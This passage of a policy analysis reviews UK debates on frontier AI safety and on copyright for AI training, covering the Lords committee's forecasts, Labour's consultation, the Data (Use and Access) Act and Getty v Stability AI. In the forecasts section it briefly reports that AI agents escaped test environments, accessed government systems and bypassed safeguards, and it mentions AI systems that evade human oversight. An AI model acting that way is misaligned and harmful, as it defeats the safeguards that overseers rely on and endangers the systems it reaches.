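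In October, the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, on the opinion site UnHerd. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

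Reynolds's argument is stronger against some laws than others. A company might well withhold a model from Britain if ministers could order it off the market. It would have less reason to leave if the law only required it to provide access that it already gives voluntarily, unless it expected to stop giving it. His warning also supports one of the Lords committee's predictions, that Britain risked becoming strategically dependent on a few overseas companies. By the end of 2026, a minister was citing that dependence as a reason not to regulate them.

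Events so far have given less support to the committee's belief that leadership in safety requires a strong commercial sector. Most leading models still come from American and Chinese companies. The institute nevertheless grew from 30 technical experts in April 2024 to more than a hundred by October 2026, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). The Commons committee called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise. However, its work depends on foreign companies' cooperation, and a larger British industry might have made that cooperation more secure.

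### The forecasts so far

The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. By early December 2026 no known AI incident had come near its threshold for a catastrophe, so the forecast will probably hold. But that would be weak evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose one person had put the chance of a catastrophe in those three years at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. Their chances of no catastrophe would have been 99 and 80 per cent, so three years without one would favour the first estimate by only about five to four.

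Changes in what AI systems can do are more informative, most clearly for cyber attacks. In early 2024 the Lords committee cited research suggesting that models could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks with little supervision. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was reporting that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had escaped from test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Attackers can use the same ability, so the Lords committee was right to warn that a leap in capability was possible within three years.

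There is less evidence about biological weapons. The Commons committee cited an October 2026 speech in which Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in using AI to develop them. That interest is evidence of motive, but it doesn't show whether a model could get an attacker past the practical obstacles that the Lords committee listed, such as obtaining materials and facilities.

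The committee's account of the immediate dangers now looks too narrow. It expected that LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier, without creating fundamentally new risks. That is still a fair description of fraud and much cyber crime, but it doesn't cover an agent that escapes from its test environment without a criminal directing it. The committee included loss of control in its general list of threats, but not among the security risks it considered most immediate.

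The committee's ten-year forecast about existential risk runs until 2034, so nobody can judge it yet. The committee also hoped that concern would decline, but it has not. In his October speech, Narayan said the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". The same day, the Cabinet Office said it would explore stronger legal protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight.

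## Did waiting settle the copyright question?

In 2024 the Lords committee doubted that the courts would settle the dispute in time. Stowell warned in a letter that ministers' silence amounted to approval of unlicensed use, and she suspected that a few large publishers would win licensing deals while smaller ones got nothing. Labour inherited the problem when it won the general election in July.

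### Labour's consultation

Stowell criticised Labour as strongly as she had her own party. When the Lords debated her committee's report on 21 November 2024, she complained, according to Hansard, that the new government had done little about a "period of protracted uncertainty" that was hurting AI start-ups as well as rightsholders. She knew that Lord Vallance had once favoured letting developers mine works unless the owner opted out. She did not reject the idea, but she wanted rightsholders to be able to check whether developers had obeyed requests to block their crawlers, and penalties for developers that had not. Under the existing system, she said, a publisher's only option was to bring a risky court case, probably to win very little money.

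Camrose, now in opposition, again raised the risk that developers would take their work abroad, and thought any solution that ignored it was almost pointless. Vallance agreed that the problem was crucial and promised a formal consultation "shortly".

The consultation opened on 17 December with four options. The government could leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow commercial text and data mining without restriction, or allow it unless the owner had opted out. Ministers preferred the opt-out, which resembled EU law, and proposed to make developers more open about their training data in return.

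The consultation had received more than 11,500 responses when it closed on 25 February 2025. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), its second report on the subject, gives the results for the 10,112 submitted through an online survey. Of these, 88 per cent supported requiring licences in every case and 0.5 per cent wanted an exception without an opt-out. Only 3 per cent, or about 300 respondents, supported the government's preferred option, which ministers had presented as a balance between the two sides.

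The survey is a poor guide to public opinion because people chose whether to respond, and creators had more reason than most to do so. It also did not measure what an exception would do to the economy. But it showed ministers that they could not expect the creative industries to accept an opt-out as a compromise. Kyle and Nandy (2025), then the technology and culture secretaries, told two Commons committees in March that they had not made a decision. They also promised not to legislate for an exception until rightsholders had a workable technical way to opt out.

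### The Data (Use and Access) Act

Peers tried to speed up the process. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, proposed amendments to a data bill already before Parliament. They would have reinforced the application of copyright law to AI models and made developers disclose which works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter supporting her, and Paul McCartney and Elton John joined the campaign. AI founders, investors and some academics called the amendments "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI". Sir Chris Bryant, a minister in both the technology and culture departments, said he accepted the aim of the amendments but thought a data bill was the wrong place for them.

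The two Houses sent the bill back and forth, a process that the law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) calls parliamentary "ping pong". Kidron's amendments failed, but the Lords won a requirement that the government publish, within nine months of the bill becoming law, an economic assessment of its four options and a report on developers' use of copyright works. The report had to cover disclosure, licensing, enforcement and technical ways to control the use of works.

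In 2024 the committee could only ask ministers to publish options for changing the law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers a deadline for assessing some of these options but did not require them to choose one.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images sued Stability AI in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Many people hoped the case would establish whether training without a licence infringed copyright in the UK. The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025 without answering that question.

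Getty had dropped its main claim, that Stability AI infringed copyright by copying its photographs for training. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It also dropped its copyright claims over the pictures the model produced.

The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" made by someone else or somewhere else. Getty said the model's weights were such a copy. Tobitt (2025) explains in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that Getty argued an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy of the work. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim because the weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited finding of trade mark infringement. Montagnon reports in *Getty granted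 permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* that the judge stated in her order that the court had not ruled on the training claim.

She let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she considered "novel and important" (CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. A win could give rightsholders a claim against companies that train models abroad and supply them in the UK, which would partly address the problem Camrose had raised. But the appeal has limits, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. The court cannot decide whether Stability AI infringed copyright by training its model, because Getty withdrew that claim.

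The committee was right to doubt the courts, but a faster ruling would not have helped much. Most large-scale training happens abroad, which Alina Trapova, a lecturer in intellectual property law at University College London, called the "elephant in the room". Ministers who said in 2024 that they were waiting for the courts were relying on a case that could not settle whether training in Britain required a licence.

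Courts elsewhere have produced mixed results. A week after the Getty judgment, a German court held that song lyrics memorised in the weights of OpenAI's models could be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026. In the United States, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. The settlement shows that piracy can be expensive, but it does not establish that a developer needs a licence to train on lawfully obtained books.

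### The committee changes its mind

The committee, now chaired by the Labour peer Baroness Keeley, published its second report on 6 March 2026 after hearing from 21 witnesses. In 2024 the committee had been willing to accept either an opt-in or an opt-out, provided creators could exercise their rights, and Stowell had said in her letter that the law needed updating. Now the committee rejected an exception with an opt-out as "not a viable foundation" for policy. It also denied that copyright law was out of date and asked ministers to publicly rule out the exception.

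This is partly because the proposal had changed. In 2024 members were discussing a voluntary code that didn't add a new copyright exception. Labour's opt-out came with a legal right to copy, so a photographer who didn't opt out would have lost the power to refuse. The committee had also looked at the EU and concluded that a similar rule there had not given rightsholders reliable control or produced a robust licensing market. That was a harsher verdict than Mollet had given it in 2023. The committee found the available opt-out tools fragmented and poorly understood, and thought they put an unreasonable burden on individual creators.

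The committee still wanted substantial new legislation to make large developers disclose information about their training data and to protect performers against digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance. It also suggested a right to payment that creators could not sign away. When it said the law was up to date, it was referring to the basic rule that people need permission to copy a work, and the exceptions to that rule.

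The committee was fairly cautious about whether training breaks the rule, leaving the interpretation to the courts and saying only that the copies made for training "may" count as reproduction. But it also argued that developers would not ask for a new exception if they thought the existing ones clearly covered them. Their request is weak evidence of doubt, since a company that expects to win in court may still want to avoid years of litigation. The committee's reasoning could also be applied to rightsholders, who called the law "absolutely clear" while supporting Kidron's amendments to reinforce it.

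The committee then asked the government to state publicly that commercial developers operating in the UK should obtain licences. Stowell had conceded in 2024 that ministers should not interpret the law, but this request was for a statement of what they expect, which is weaker than a legal opinion.

### The case for an exception

techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, disagreed with the committee's recommendations. It argued that more clarity about text and data mining would attract investment in developing, adapting and using AI. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition had told the committee that public spending on AI would not be enough if start-ups could not get the data they needed.

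Meta supplied the most specific figures, from a study by the consultancy Europe Economics and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. The study estimated that the UK would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. In the study's survey, 66 per cent of respondents said they would take projects abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and the UK did not.

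If those estimates were right, an exception would at least double investment. But the respondents were developers, investors and others in the AI sector, who had an interest in saying they would leave. The study also left out costs to the creative industries. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained, which certifies companies that train on licensed data, pointed out that the largest technology companies had based themselves outside the UK long before generative AI. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, found little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies put their key operations elsewhere.

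The committee's economic argument also has a gap. It compared the £124 billion that the creative industries added to the economy in 2023 with about £12 billion from the AI sector in 2024. Those totals show which sector is larger, but ministers judging a copyright exception would need to know how much each sector would gain or lose from one, and nobody had a reliable estimate. The government expects the largest economic benefits to come from businesses using AI, which they can do with models trained abroad. That somewhat weakens the case for an exception, though not for companies that want to adapt models in Britain.

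CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed a narrower change. It suggested extending the existing research exception to all development work before a product reaches the market, when duties to disclose and obtain licences would begin. Google and Microsoft also disliked the present limit to non-commercial research, because universities and companies often develop AI together and it is hard to say where such research ends. The News Media Association objected that publishers would lose their bargaining power at the stage when they most needed it. It has a point, because a developer that has already trained its model has less reason to pay for the text. CREATe's plan would work only if the later duty to obtain a licence covered what the developer had already copied, and if rightsholders could find out what that was.

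### The government's answer in 2026

The government published its report and economic assessment on 18 March, as the Act required. It dropped its preference for an opt-out but adopted none of the other options, citing limited evidence and differing approaches abroad. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the creative industries had strongly opposed both kinds of exception, while developers feared that keeping or tightening the law would make Britain less competitive. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, all the options remained under consideration.

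Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, cited the committee in her defence, saying its report had recognised that "it will take time to get this right" (quoted in Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing*). The committee had supported gathering more evidence, but it had also said that prolonged uncertainty had "stalled both licensing and investment" and had asked for a final decision within twelve months.

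The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026) followed on 15 May and changed little. Ministers had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to the law firm Berry Smith's summary, *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Keeley welcomed the confirmation that ministers no longer preferred an opt-out. Her committee had asked them to rule it out, which would have made clear to developers that they could not expect a future exception to replace licences.

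The delay was partly defensible. If ministers had legislated quickly in 2024 or early 2025, they might well have enacted an opt-out, which was then their preferred policy. Kendall later acknowledged that no workable version was available, and Trapova had urged the government to "slow down" for much the same reason. This was a good reason not to rush a new exception, but a weaker one for delaying action on disclosure. Ministers had agreed in April 2024 that developers should be more open, and rightsholders needed that information whether or not the law on training changed.

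Progress on disclosure was still slow in the summer of 2026. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, for a legal duty to disclose training data. On 27 August the government replied that it would look at best practice as part of a review it had announced in March. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote in her letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that it was unclear which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments. She also asked when the government would launch a consultation on digital replicas that it had scheduled for the summer.

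A week later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked plan for an opt-out in Australia. The Lords committee had held up the Australian government as an example because it had ruled out a broad exception in October 2025. The kind of public promise the committee wanted from British ministers would therefore have given rightsholders some reassurance, but a later change of policy could still have undone it.

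### Who got the licensing deals

Developers signed more licences while governments deliberated. CREATe had recorded 120 known agreements worldwide by December 2025, and the music companies Universal and Warner had made deals with the AI music services Udio and Suno. Antony Walker of techUK told the committee that most of the announced deals were between American companies.

Stowell's suspicion about small rightsholders looks right. techUK said model developers often overlooked content providers that had less to offer than the largest publishers. That admission is fairly credible, because techUK opposed the committee's proposals and had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Small AI companies also struggled to meet large publishers' terms. Small rightsholders are partly to blame, since Ali said some refused deals with start-ups in the hope of better ones from the biggest developers.

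A licensing deal does not guarantee that the creator of the work gets paid. The Society of Authors described authors who had been included in AI licences without learning who had used their books. Directors and performers often sign all their rights over to producers. Reema Selhi, of the artists' rights body DACS, said that many of the announced "licences" were contracts for access to material and did not pay rightsholders as a copyright licence would.

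The evidence that the government's delay held back licensing is weaker. Selhi said several image-generation companies had told her they wanted to wait for the consultation before discussing licences. But American law was also unsettled, and American companies still made most of the deals. One likely reason is that American courts can award fixed damages for each infringed work, while British claimants generally have to prove their losses. A developer that could owe huge damages in the United States may buy a licence even if it thinks it would win in court, but it has less reason to do so in Britain.

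Google told the committee that it should not have to license material freely available on the open web, though it would pay for archives, specialised datasets and works whose owners had opted out. The market had developed in roughly this way, with companies paying for material they could not easily collect themselves. Unlicensed use of public web pages was therefore normal by 2026, but it had been common before Stowell wrote her letter, so the government's silence probably prolonged the practice more than it created it.

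Licences would not solve all of creators' problems. In surveys cited to the committee, 58 per cent of photographers said they had lost work to generative AI, and 86 per cent of authors said AI had reduced their earnings. Photographers could still lose commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures, although they might at least be paid for the training.

Collective licensing has made some progress. The Copyright Licensing Agency introduced a licence for commercial text and data mining in 2024 and was preparing another for AI training. In a DACS survey, 84 per cent of artists said they would license their work for training if they were paid. In her October letter, Dinenage asked what the government was doing to help this market develop for smaller creators. Stowell had asked Camrose almost the same question in May 2024.
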